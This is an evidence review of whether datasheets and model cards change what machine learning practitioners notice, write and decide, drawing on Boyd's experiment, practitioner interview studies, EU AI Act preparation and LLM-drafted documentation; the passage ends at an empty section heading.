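# Does AI documentation change what people do? Evidence from practitioner interviews and user studies

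## What documentation is supposed to change, and what would show that it does

AI documentation is written information about an AI system's data, its model and the product built around them. The model is a program that learns patterns from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, an approach called machine learning. It learns unwanted patterns along with useful ones, and someone who downloads a dataset or a finished model often knows little about its origins. In 2018, machine learning researchers proposed two of the best-known documentation formats, the datasheet and the model card, to provide that information. A datasheet answers set questions about how people made a dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card is a short document that states what a model does, how its developers tested it, and its intended and unintended uses.

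Advocates of AI documentation expect it to change the behavior of practitioners, the people whose job is to build or manage machine learning data, models or products.

### The two documents

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) adapted a practice from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has roughly fifty questions in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question under composition is whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, such as by age or gender, and in what proportions. Another, under uses, is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" The team worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no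 answers. They wanted dataset creators to read the whole list before collecting anything, then answer each group at the matching stage of the work.

They spent about a year revising the list, with comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners, civil servants and lawyers, and tried it with product teams at two large US technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams were likely to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, so the later version spreads them across the other sections. This is a small piece of evidence, from the proposal itself, that a form's layout affects what people write in it.

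*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a companion document of one to two pages for a trained model. Its nine sections run from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. A typical prompt is "What are foreseeable salient factors for which model performance may vary", and another is whether developers mean the model to inform decisions about matters such as health or safety. The main technical requirement is disaggregated evaluation, reporting errors separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as older men, instead of as one average. In the sample card for a smile detector, when the model labeled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. The card's caveats section also notes that the evaluation does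 not capture race or skin type.

Mitchell and colleagues had in mind models with one task and a measurable error rate. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting evaluations of general-purpose AI, points out that the original guidance predates such systems and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Results about the original format may therefore apply only partly to documentation for large general-purpose models.

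### Reflection and informed choice

Gebru and colleagues state two main objectives for dataset documentation. The first is to get dataset creators to reflect carefully on how they create, distribute and maintain a dataset, including its assumptions, risks and possible harms. The second is to give dataset consumers, the people who train or test models on datasets, the information they need to choose a suitable dataset and avoid accidentally misusing it.

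In proposing model cards, Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on the reader. They list people who might use a card, from model developers and software engineers to policymakers and the individuals whom a model affects. They expect cards to help these readers compare models or judge whether one suits a purpose. For writers, they argue that "the process of ethical contemplation is worthwhile" even when it yields no precise solution. *ABOUT ML* (2019), a survey of documentation templates, found that the templates commonly aimed to make practitioners reflect on ethical concerns at every stage.

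Either of these claims can be true without the other. A creator who answers every question honestly but never shares the datasheet has reflected, though no reader has benefited. A script that counted the images in each group and filled in the figures would help readers without making the creator reflect. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process for this reason, and add that writing by hand gives creators a chance to change what they are doing while they still can. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity. They doubt that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, and also recommend outside audits and adversarial testing.

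Neither proposal tested whether the documents change behavior. Each team filled in two sample documents, which shows that the forms are usable. Gebru and colleagues also report that by early 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets inside product teams, and academic researchers had released datasets with datasheets attached. They conclude that datasheets had already begun to increase transparency and accountability. This uptake alone doesn't support that conclusion, because people can write datasheets without anyone thinking harder or choosing differently as a result.

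Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, looked for evidence of that further kind. They reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and identified four ways documentation might improve governance, meaning the rules, reviews and habits an organization uses to control the risks of its AI. The first two are informing people who use a dataset or model later and prompting ethical deliberation. These correspond closely to informed choice and reflection, except that the review includes deliberation by readers as well. Third, documentation might help teams talk to each other, since a designer who has skimmed a model card can ask better questions of the data scientist who built the model. Fourth, it might raise the general standard of work. A team that has to justify its choices in writing may make them more carefully, and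 it will have a record to show a new colleague or an auditor.

Winecoff and Bogen describe direct evidence linking documentation to better governance outcomes as limited. Most of the frameworks on their list were supported only by a feasibility analysis, in which someone completed the form for a real or hypothetical dataset or model without studying how practitioners would use it. Eleven of the empirical studies put practitioners in a controlled research setting and seven examined practice in real workplaces, while others analyzed published documents. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance instead of applying fixed inclusion rules, and stopped when further papers yielded no new themes. This is a reasonable way to map ideas and obstacles, but it can't measure how often documentation works.

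### From the document to the product

"Changing behavior" involves several events, any of which may not happen. Gebru and colleagues wrote a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. According to the datasheet, 77.5% of the people are male, 83.5% are White and 8.47% are Black. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to use these photographs to train a system that unlocks an office door when it recognizes an employee.

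Somebody first has to write the datasheet, and they need figures to fill in the breakdown by race. The collection's creators released it in 2007 without those figures, which come from a 2014 report by other researchers, who had crowd workers label the faces. An engineer at the company then has to open the datasheet, even though it is easier to go straight to the images.

She also has to understand what she reads. The table gives race as crowd workers perceived it, which is only a rough guide to skin tone, and accuracy can be high on average and still poor for a small group. To notice a problem, she then has to connect the percentage to her own task and see that the door may stay shut for some of the staff. Gebru and colleagues cite a precedent, a test of three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. Performance was near perfect for lighter-skinned men, while error rates for darker-skinned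 women reached 33%.

After noticing this, she may decide to gather more photographs, test the model on each group separately, or advise against using the collection. Or she may write down the concern and carry on as planned. The product changes only if the team carries out a different decision within its schedule and budget. Someone has to pay for the new photographs, the team has to retrain the model, and the door has to open as reliably for dark-skinned employees as for everyone else.

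Documentation can affect a dataset more directly through the person who writes it than through those who read it. A creator who reads the question about subpopulations before collecting any data may see that news photographs will produce a lopsided collection and look for other sources. Later users then benefit from the changed dataset even if they never open the datasheet.

A reader can drop out at any of the five steps after writing: opening, understanding, noticing, deciding, and changing the product. If four in five readers who reached each step completed it, only about a third would complete all five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The rate is invented, but it illustrates why success at an early step is weak evidence of success at the last. The later steps can also happen without any document. The engineer might scroll through the photographs and see for herself that most of them show white men. Crediting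 the datasheet therefore requires some idea of what she would have done without it.

### What each method can show

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but leaves room to follow up. By interviewing the engineer, a researcher would learn what she remembers, thinks of datasheets and is willing to say about her employer. Interviews are a good way to learn about reasons, such as why a team leaves a form half empty, and about who can veto a change, but a poor way to learn how often something happens or what caused it. People forget details and tidy up their accounts, and those who volunteer to talk about documentation may care about it more than their colleagues do.

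A think-aloud study relies less on participants' memory. Participants say what they are thinking while they do a task, and the researcher records what is on their screens. If the engineer opens the datasheet after three minutes and mentions skin tone after ten, the recording captures both events. But the setting is artificial. She works for an hour on a made-up problem, with a researcher listening and no manager waiting for the result. Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), used such a setting because every participant had to face the same problem and the researcher had to control the mix of faces in the data, which was not feasible in people's ordinary work. Boyd also warns that talking can slow people down, so the times in such a study may not match those of normal work.

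Neither method on its own shows what would have happened without the datasheet, but a randomized experiment can. If chance decides which engineers receive a datasheet, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in how many notice the problem is an effect of the datasheet if it is larger than luck would explain. The experiment shows that effect only for the task it used and the outcomes it measured. In a group of eleven, one person changes the result by nine percentage points, so a trial with groups that small can reliably detect only large effects.

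A field experiment applies randomization to real work. A company could attach datasheets to a random half of the datasets in its internal catalog, record which datasets its engineers choose over the following year, and test the resulting products. This would measure effects on decisions and products, the steps that matter most to the people the system affects. The experiment would need the company's consent and many projects, and engineers in the two groups would have to avoid sharing datasheets. Counting published datasheets or model cards is much easier, but it shows only whether people wrote them and what they included.

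### Four studies of writers and readers

Four studies form the core of the direct evidence on practitioners. Boyd combined two of the methods above by having 23 machine learning engineers think aloud while working with a set of face images and randomly assigning 11 of them to receive a datasheet. Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied dataset creators in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, had them answer the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again. They say this was not an evaluation of datasheets, because participants got all the questions at once in a Word document, without the guidance on when to answer each one.

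For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed people at AI platform companies, large technology corporations and consulting firms whose jobs included developing or implementing documentation. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) focused on readers of documentation, mainly non-expert analysts, who use machine learning models at work without formal training in the field. They compared a static model card, which can only be read, with an interactive one that also lets readers test the model on examples and data.

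| Study | Year | Participants | Method | Writers or readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | 2020 (dissertation), 2021 (article) | 23 machine learning engineers | Think-aloud task with random assignment, then interview | Readers of a datasheet |
| Heger and colleagues | 2022 | 14 practitioners at one company | Interviews before and after a writing exercise | Writers of data documentation |
| Chang and Custis | 2022 | 24 practitioners at various organizations | Semi-structured interviews | Writers and those who introduce documentation at work |
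| Crisan and colleagues | 2022 | 10 experts, then 20 non-expert analysts | Semi-structured interviews with think-aloud | Readers of model cards |

Winecoff and Bogen class the two studies of writers as "real-world" and the two studies of readers as lab studies. The "real-world" label needs care because the evidence from Heger and colleagues and from Chang and Custis is what people told interviewers about their real jobs and, in Heger and colleagues' study, also what they wrote for an exercise. None of the four teams followed a product through to release.

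## Whether readers of a datasheet notice more ethical problems

Of the four core studies, only Boyd's randomly assigned who received documentation, so it is the most direct test of whether a datasheet helps readers notice problems. More of the 11 people with a datasheet than of the 12 without one raised an ethical issue unprompted, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures below come from chapter 3 of her dissertation, which predates the 2021 article.

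### A camera system for a jewelry chain

Boyd recruited participants through a machine learning meetup, online forums and referrals, and gave each of them a $40 gift card. Twelve were workers, eight were students, two were managers and one was a volunteer. They had 3.5 years of experience on average. Each worked alone on their own computer, using their own software.

The task concerned a national jewelry chain that wanted to hide cameras at eye level in its stores. Its first model would detect faces and collect pictures of customers. Later the chain would add customer files and incident reports to catch repeat offenders, and it might eventually try to identify suspicious behavior. Participants had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a set of photographs for this, and thought aloud as they worked.

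Boyd planted several ethical problems. The people in the photographs and the shoppers might not have agreed to this use. A system that flags suspicious behavior could punish people who have done nothing. She also chose the 171 photographs so that about 89% showed people who appeared to be white and 71% showed people who appeared to be men. A model trained on them might work worse for everyone else. She told participants that she wanted to learn how engineers work with unfamiliar training data, and revealed her interest in ethics only afterwards.

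What she wanted to observe was ethical sensitivity, a concept that other researchers had studied in professions such as nursing and accounting. She divides it into three activities:

- Recognition is the moment a person mentions an ethical issue in the task.
- Particularization is building an understanding of the issue's details, such as who is affected and what can be done.
- Judgment is considering or choosing a course of action. Participants usually signaled it with phrases like "I would" or "we should".

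People may notice an ethical problem and not mention it, so Boyd gave each participant three opportunities to raise one. The first was during the task itself, when nobody had brought up ethics. She then asked indirect interview questions, such as what the model would not be useful for and whether the participant would want other data. Finally, she asked directly whether they had noticed any potential ethical or legal issues.

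### Who raised an issue, and when

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet opened it, which surprised Boyd. Three of them exclaimed at its length and turned to something else, but came back when they had questions about the data. During the task, seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet.

| When the participant first mentioned an issue | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
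|---|---|---|
| During the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In reply to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The only participant who never named an issue had a datasheet and did not open it.

The screen recordings give some reason to think the datasheet itself contributed. Of the seven people with a datasheet who raised issues, four raised their first while reading it. The other three were looking at the task description or the photographs, as were all four people who spoke up in the group without a datasheet. About the same number in each group therefore spoke up while looking at materials both groups had, and the difference came from people reading the datasheet. Some of those four might have spoken up later anyway.

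Boyd wrote the datasheet and disclosed two of the problems in it. She adapted it from information published with the original photographs and added fictional details. One answer acknowledged that people might have posted pictures of others without permission. Two participants (P3 and P21) raised their first issue, privacy, while reading that answer. They understood a disclosed problem and thought it important, which is useful but different from discovering one themselves.

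The other two were reading about how the company had gathered the images. P1 reasoned that the collection would share the demographics of the website it came from. P17 stopped at a phrase about a visual check for "basic demographic representativeness", wondered how anyone had done that, and recalled that image processing often has trouble with skin tones. The phrase was a reassurance, so P17 was not repeating a warning from the datasheet. Boyd counts six times when the datasheet prompted someone to recognize an ethical issue, including later issues from the same people. Three of these came during technical passages. She takes this as support for the idea that a plain description of a dataset can prompt people to think about ethics.

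The most explicit warning came in a later answer, where she wrote that the dataset might not represent the population in skin color, age and gender, and advised adding examples from minority groups. Five of the 11 people who had this warning mentioned biased training data during the task, compared with four of the 12 who didn't have it. These counts are approximate because the dissertation's table adds up to 17 mentions of this issue, while its text gives 15. The difference was small even though the datasheet gave its most direct help on this issue, perhaps because anyone could see the imbalance by scrolling through the pictures.

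Not everyone noticed the demographic imbalance in the photographs. P10, who had no datasheet, mentioned a well-known project on bias in face recognition within 90 seconds, before opening them, but then looked at them and judged them "almost uniformly distributed". A table of demographic figures might have corrected that impression.

### From noticing to a plan

P3 and P11 both had a datasheet and read it very differently. P3 spent 9 minutes and 17 seconds discussing ethical issues aloud, longer than anyone else. The datasheet's existence reassured P3 a little because it suggested that somebody had already raised the concerns, but P3 kept questioning it. P3 asked why the company had deleted some images, and whether it had used an existing model to pick out the faces and so kept only those that a computer recognizes easily. P3 also pointed out that GitHub, the code-sharing site where the company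 stored the photographs, keeps old versions of files, so someone who asked the company to remove an embarrassing picture could still find it there.

P11 called face detection "fun and scary" after 51 seconds, then read the whole datasheet while joking that much of it was irrelevant to the job. P11 asked "do I care?" about whether the data could identify individuals, and answered no. P11 later reached the question of whether anyone had analyzed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it. The answer given was just "No", and P11 said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Reading that nobody had done this analysis raised more concern for P11 than several paragraphs of description had.

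Three people without a datasheet still reflected at length, working through an issue aloud during the task for about three and a half minutes in one case and more than seven in the other two. The average among everyone who worked through an issue aloud was just under four minutes. Boyd says a datasheet might make this thinking more efficient, but that three people are too few to support the claim.

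Readers of the datasheet also reached different conclusions from one another. P3 feared that police responding to a false match could mistake a customer's wallet for a gun. P23, who also had a datasheet, thought missing a thief was worse than a false alarm and would accept more false alarms. P20, who had no datasheet, asked whether recovering a $500 ring was worth putting lives at risk. Participants' beliefs about police, thieves and shops shaped these views, and a datasheet about photographs doesn't cover those subjects.

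The clearest difference in judgment is that all four participants who suggested replacing the dataset entirely had a datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing more about where the data came from gave them the confidence to reject it. By this reference's own calculation, a split of four to none would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, but Boyd recorded many judgments, and this one stood out only after the results were in. She had also advised readers of the datasheet to be cautious about using the dataset on its own, so these participants may partly have been following her advice.

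Other judgments don't fit the pattern. P10, who had no datasheet, considered stopping the project altogether, which is more drastic than finding new photographs. The datasheet recommended oversampling, which means giving the model extra examples from underrepresented groups. Two people who had that recommendation proposed oversampling, but so did three who didn't have it. Many of the judgments about bias came after Boyd had told participants in the interview that women and some skin tones were underrepresented and asked what they would do about it, so those judgments show how people respond to a problem once someone has pointed it out.

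### How much the comparison can support

Boyd's chapter title claims that datasheets "help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues", but she concludes more cautiously that such documents may prompt recognition. The main comparison, 64% against 33%, has a two-sided p-value of about 0.22 under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups. If datasheets made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this unlikely in about 22% of such experiments. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they treat an effect as established. These statistics are this reference's own calculations from Boyd's counts.

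The result doesn't show that datasheets are useless either. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 9 percentage points in favor of having no datasheet to 59 points in favor of having one. If one fewer person with a datasheet and one more person without one had spoken up, the comparison would have been 55% against 42%. An experiment would need about 42 people in each group, nearly four times as many as Boyd had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 64% against 33%.

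Even a larger experiment of the same kind would measure what people mention, which may differ from what they notice. Someone without a datasheet might see that most of the faces are white but not mention it because the assignment looks purely technical. Boyd acknowledges that the two groups may have noticed issues at the same rate, but argues that a datasheet still achieves its aim if it signals to engineers that the context of the data is relevant to their job. This is a fair reply for a team, since colleagues can discuss only what somebody brings up. But it changes the claim from datasheets helping people notice problems to datasheets making people more willing to mention them.

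She also reports that participants with datasheets mentioned issues "earlier", meaning at an earlier stage of questioning. She recorded clock times but did not trust them for this, because it was often hard to say when recognition began. Calling face recognition "scary" counted as recognition, but describing a troubling use of it without objecting did not. Everyone who made such ambiguous remarks later raised a clear issue during the task, so the totals were unaffected. She concludes that recognition may be a gradual realization rather than the single moment of awakening that earlier literature had led her to expect. She coded the transcripts herself while watching recordings that often showed the datasheet on the screen, so knowing who had one could have influenced close decisions.

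The timing of the study may have made both groups more aware of ethical problems. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and Boyd notes that participants may have been thinking about race and policing more than usual. One participant without a datasheet mentioned the political climate when explaining why the store's data would be biased. Because both groups worked in the same month, the news can't easily explain the difference between them. But the timing does make the results harder to apply to calmer periods or less publicized problems, and Boyd recommends testing subtler ones.

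The datasheet was also unusually good. It answered nearly every question and disclosed its own weaknesses. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) summarizes findings by Heger and colleagues that data documentation in workplaces was often piecemeal and narrow, which gives engineers less to react to.

### Asking people directly

The simplest alternative to a datasheet is to ask people directly about ethical issues. Eight people had not mentioned ethics during the task or the six interview questions that followed. When Boyd then asked them about it, seven named an issue, and the eighth was the one who had not opened the datasheet. Five of the seven were in the group without a datasheet, so all 12 people in that group had now named an issue. Boyd concludes that simply asking technologists about potential ethical issues may help a lot.

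This was not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the direct question came last, after 25 minutes with the materials and several questions about the model's limits. Participants could also tell from the question what kind of answer Boyd was looking for. Some may have already noticed an issue without mentioning it, and others may have thought of one only when asked. Boyd adds that asking the same question at every meeting could produce a habitual "no", and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

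Boyd's results can't show which part of the datasheet led people to raise ethical issues. It contained facts about the data, explicit warnings and direct questions about ethics, while the other group had no extra document. A third group could have received the photographs and the task with one extra line asking them to note any ethical concerns as they planned. If they raised as many issues as the people with a datasheet, a company could get much of the benefit without writing one. The datasheet might still help people understand those issues, since a question supplies no figures on skin tone or information about consent.

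Several participants wanted someone they could consult, in addition to someone who would ask them questions. They mentioned the company's lawyers or an independent ethics body, and P4 said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

### Similar experiments since 2020

No one appears to have replicated Boyd's experiment, and few researchers have run anything like it. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of responsible AI work in industry, which means developing and deploying AI with attention to fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. In one of the reviewed studies, practitioners said a Google guidebook had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. That is encouraging, but it relies on people's own accounts of what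 helped them.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, found a similar gap in 37 publications about 27 tools, including documentation templates. Most evaluations examined whether people could use a tool easily, and few examined whether it changed how they developed AI. The paper distinguishes efficacy, whether a tool can produce the desired result under ideal experimental conditions, from effectiveness, whether it makes a difference in real use. Boyd tested efficacy, because her participants had a complete datasheet one click away, worked alone and had no other deadlines.

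Practitioners have also become more aware of ethical problems since 2020. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, while later studies describe much wider awareness. If more engineers would now raise a concern unaided, a datasheet can't increase that number as much. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise to do it well. A new experiment might therefore be more informative if it measured whether a datasheet helps engineers understand a problem and choose a sound remedy, rather than how many mention one.

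## Whether writing documentation makes people reflect, and why many do not write it

Boyd carefully wrote the datasheet used in her experiment herself. In ordinary work, the people who made the dataset write it. When researchers asked such people to fill in a datasheet, most wrote little, and few connected the questions to possible harm until an interviewer raised the subject.

### What 14 practitioners wrote

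Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 people twice each in the summer of 2020. The participants came from four teams and included data scientists, software engineers and researchers. The paper doesn't name their company, but four of its five authors worked at Microsoft. Between the interviews, participants received a 15-page form with all 51 datasheet questions and a detailed example to follow.

Twelve people completed the form. The team analyzed 11 of the responses, because two colleagues had described the same dataset almost identically. Only one response was consistently detailed. The software engineer who wrote it spent five to six hours on the exercise, mostly noting where the company already kept the information. The others took between 30 minutes and three hours. Most people answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to explain. When they didn't know an answer, they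 often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one person asked a colleague for help.

Participants did not respond well to the questions about harm. Five people gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks their dataset should not be used for. Others listed only restrictions that policies or regulations already imposed. One data scientist objected to the question about the dataset's impact on the people in it, saying that documentation should record approved uses because "any data, you could abuse".

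Heger and colleagues conclude that participants cared much more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether they should use it. A collection of employee photographs might have every privacy approval and still be unsuitable for training the office-door system described earlier, because it contains too few dark-skinned faces.

Participants did not connect the questions to responsible AI until an interviewer prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even one who had trained to be their team's responsible AI contact listed other benefits of documentation first. After prompting, participants could often make the connection, which suggests that some had the relevant knowledge but that the form alone did not prompt them to use it. Boyd saw something similar when she asked her participants directly about ethics.

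Some participants found that the exercise made them think. A software engineer called it "thought provoking" and said it had brought other datasets to mind. A project manager liked the idea of people considering the questions even if they couldn't answer them, although this manager had sorted the questions by how often they applied instead of answering them for one dataset. A data scientist thought leading questions could teach dataset owners about responsible AI, but also said, "I can get done with this datasheet by filling minimal amount of information".

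These comments show that documentation can prompt reflection, but nobody reported changing a dataset as a result. The exercise gave participants little chance to, because the datasets already existed and the easiest time to change them had passed. The questions suit fixed collections, but ten of the 14 participants chose data that arrives continuously, so a question such as how many examples the dataset contains had no stable answer. The study is therefore better evidence of what busy people write when nobody requires a good answer than of how well datasheets work.

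That evidence limits how far Boyd's experiment applies to workplaces because, as Heger and colleagues point out, such research assumes good documentation exists. A short answer can still be useful, as when a bare "No" unsettled one of Boyd's participants by revealing a gap. But a "no" to the question about unsuitable uses could reassure a reader who should be worried.

From the interviews and forms, Heger and colleagues derived seven requirements for better documentation:

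- Explain how each question relates to responsible AI. Someone who reports that a dataset identifies demographic groups could, for example, get guidance on testing a model for unequal error rates.
- Make the work practical, for instance by letting a finished document speed up approvals.
- Adapt the questions to the dataset, such as whether it changes constantly or will leave the company.
- Automate simple tasks without automating away responsibility.
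- Tell writers that their audience includes people who have never seen the dataset.
- Standardize the documents and keep them in one central place.
- Build documentation into the tools and routines people already use.

### Obstacles for people who already document

The 24 people Chang and Custis interviewed had more reason to care about documentation, since it was already part of their jobs. Fourteen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. Chang and Custis group the obstacles these people described by whether they concern why to document, how to do it or what to write.

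The main reason many people did not write documentation was that employers seldom rewarded it. Some engineers said documentation did not count toward performance reviews or promotion, so they preferred technical projects. A data scientist interviewed by Heger and colleagues said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." A startup founder called documentation a "luxury", and the chief technology officer of a startup expected that the board would rather hire another data scientist than a risk manager. At a large company, a policy manager said that teams struggled to see why the questions in a model card were relevant to their work. Heger and colleagues heard much the same about datasheets.

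People who are willing to write documentation may still lack the facts they need. One data scientist told Chang and Custis about writing new code to answer each question about the data and going from person to person to learn about a single feature. In one case, a model changed many times within a few months and its owner then left the company, which made it hard for colleagues to update the documentation.

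Deciding what to write was also hard. Nine of the 24 used public templates such as model cards, and one described shortening a template because it had too many questions. People worried that a long document would go unread and that a short one would leave out the model's limits. Engineers found it hard to explain technical details to a general audience. Several participants had particular trouble with questions about how others might misuse a dataset or model.

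This last difficulty comes partly from a lack of information. An engineer who builds a model that recognizes objects in photographs may never meet the customers who use it, and cannot list everything they might do with it. Chang and Custis recommend sharing the work with product managers, business analysts and designers, some of whom know the customers better. That would probably improve the answers, but the engineer may no longer be the one thinking them through.

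Participants also said that documentation, among other benefits, helped new colleagues get started, saved time on later projects and made errors easier to trace. Their job is to promote or produce documentation, and Chang and Custis did not measure any of these benefits. To support the claim that documentation helps teams find biases, they quote a participant who credits rigorous testing before launch, which a team could do without writing a document. The choice of participants probably makes the benefits look more common than they are, while the obstacles may be worse at companies that have not started writing documentation.

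### Making documentation compulsory

Chang and Custis recommend forcing functions, which are rules or routines that stop work until documentation exists. Their participants gave four examples: requiring documents for the review before a product launch, listing them among a project's deliverables, assigning them as tasks in the team's work plan, and running meetings around them. An engineer whose team assigned documentation as tasks said that finishing the task was a reward in itself.

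A forcing function gets documents written more reliably than it gets people to think about what they write. A launch reviewer who checks only that every box contains text will pass one-word answers. One participant described a stronger arrangement, in which business analysts wrote requirements, developers built to those requirements, and testers checked the result. A vague document caused trouble for the next person in line, who could send it back. Chang and Custis offer these as examples from practice and do not compare teams that used them with teams that did not.

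A law can impose the same kind of rule on a whole industry. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for AI systems it classes as high-risk, covering their purpose, data, testing and risk management. The EU has postponed the requirements for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Research therefore cannot yet show how people behave under the law, only how they prepare for it.

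In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) designed templates for the Act and interviewed 15 people about them, mostly researchers and developers in industry. Seven worried that the templates would overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. Five found them easier to follow than other templates such as datasheets, which they considered more abstract. Developers were likely to record information mainly if software captured it while they wrote code. These complaints closely resemble those Heger and colleagues heard in 2020, so the prospect of a legal duty had not made the work feel less burdensome. The interviews covered the templates' usability and did not test whether filling them in changed anyone's mind about a system.

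More recently, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 professionals about preparing for the Act. They focused on requirements engineering, the work of specifying what a system must do and checking that it does. Fourteen of the 15 professionals rated the Act as at least rather important for their organization or projects, but only one reported that internal requirements were fully in place and monitored. Seven spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking legal obligations. One said the main challenge was finding the capacity for this alongside daily delivery pressure. The sample is small and leans toward organizations already interested in the Act, so preparation elsewhere may be further behind.

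Twelve of the 15 said legal and liability risks were among their main concerns about failing to comply. Fear of liability gives a company a reason to pay for documentation, which many of Chang and Custis's participants lacked. But it may also encourage the narrow focus on what is permitted that Heger and colleagues observed. One of their participants wanted documentation to "keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted". A team with that aim could complete its documentation without asking whether the product is a good idea. However, the Act also covers risk management, and an engineer with a concern can point to a legal duty when asking for time to investigate. Researchers could learn which effect is stronger by comparing the same teams' documents and product decisions before and after the deadline.

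### Automation and reflection

Practitioners often ask for automation, and with good reason, because data changes and a document written two years ago may now be wrong. Several of the people Heger and colleagues interviewed trusted the code that produced a dataset more than any description of it. A software engineer added that the team would be more willing to keep a question if software could easily fill in the answer. That preference would favor questions about file sizes and dates over questions about harm, which are the ones meant to make people think.

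Heger and colleagues suggest that software could copy in facts the company already holds, such as a privacy approval, and flag answers that need updating. People would still answer the questions that call for judgment. This division was easy to maintain in 2020 because an ordinary script could not write a plausible paragraph about unsuitable uses, but a large language model can.

In an early test, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) used language models to extract datasheet-style information from 12 scientific papers about datasets (*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*). GPT-3.5, the better of the two models, was about 81% accurate, but it was also more prone to making things up. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) generated whole model cards for 48 popular models from their files and research papers (*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*). A jury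 of other language models judged 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct. Most of the others had an error in one of their 34 sections.

The drafts were weaker in sections that require judgment. Toma and colleagues compared them with the models' existing cards and found the lowest similarity in sections such as recommendations, caveats and the reasons for choosing the data. The caveats section was empty in 12 of the generated cards, compared with three of the existing ones. The drafts drew more on research papers than on any other source. The sampled models already had long, detailed cards, so drafts would probably be worse for poorly documented models, which need them most.

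Newer language models may make fewer mistakes, but even if a draft were perfect, the dataset's creator would have nothing left to work out. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, nine of the 15 professionals were willing to hand documentation and the tracing of requirements to AI agents, and eight preferred an assistant whose work a human must approve. Approval could mean an hour of careful checking or one click. Toma and colleagues evaluated the drafts but not the people who would approve them, so their results don't show how much those people would still think about the dataset. An experiment could give some dataset creators a finished draft and others a blank form, then compare the problems they find and the changes they make to the data.

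### Prompting the writer

Software can also prompt people to write without writing for them. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) first checked how much help writers might need by examining 132 published model documents. Most of these followed or claimed to follow the model card format, but only 35% discussed ethics or bias, and 32% said when people should not use the model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, labels each model's description a "model card" and offers training materials on writing one, yet only one of the 50 descriptions sampled there discussed ethics or bias.

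They then built DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card beside the data scientist's code. It shows a short explanation when the writer hovers over a heading, links to good examples, and displays a warning if the writer tries to export a card with empty sections. These features are nudges, meaning they steer people toward a choice without forcing them.

To test DocML, Bhat and colleagues randomly divided 16 people into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without, and told both groups about model cards. Everyone received code and a poor, incomplete card. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card again. Three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, while nobody in the other group did.

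The result is promising but weak. By this reference's calculation, the p-value is about 0.20, so chance could easily explain the difference. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to DocML only at the end of the second task. If that person is counted as working without the tool, the comparison becomes two of seven with it against one of nine without it. The tool also did not make the cards more accurate overall. The original card contradicted the code in three places, and participants with DocML made nine corrections to these errors in total, while those without it made ten.

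Writing down that a model uses race is useful because a colleague can then question it, but it is different from deciding whether the model should use race. Bhat and colleagues also say that a laboratory is a poor place to study nudging, since they had just reminded everyone about model cards. In ordinary work, people without the tool might not think of model cards at all, which could make the tool's effect larger. But people who see the same warning every week may learn to click past it.

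## Whether readers understand model cards and choose differently

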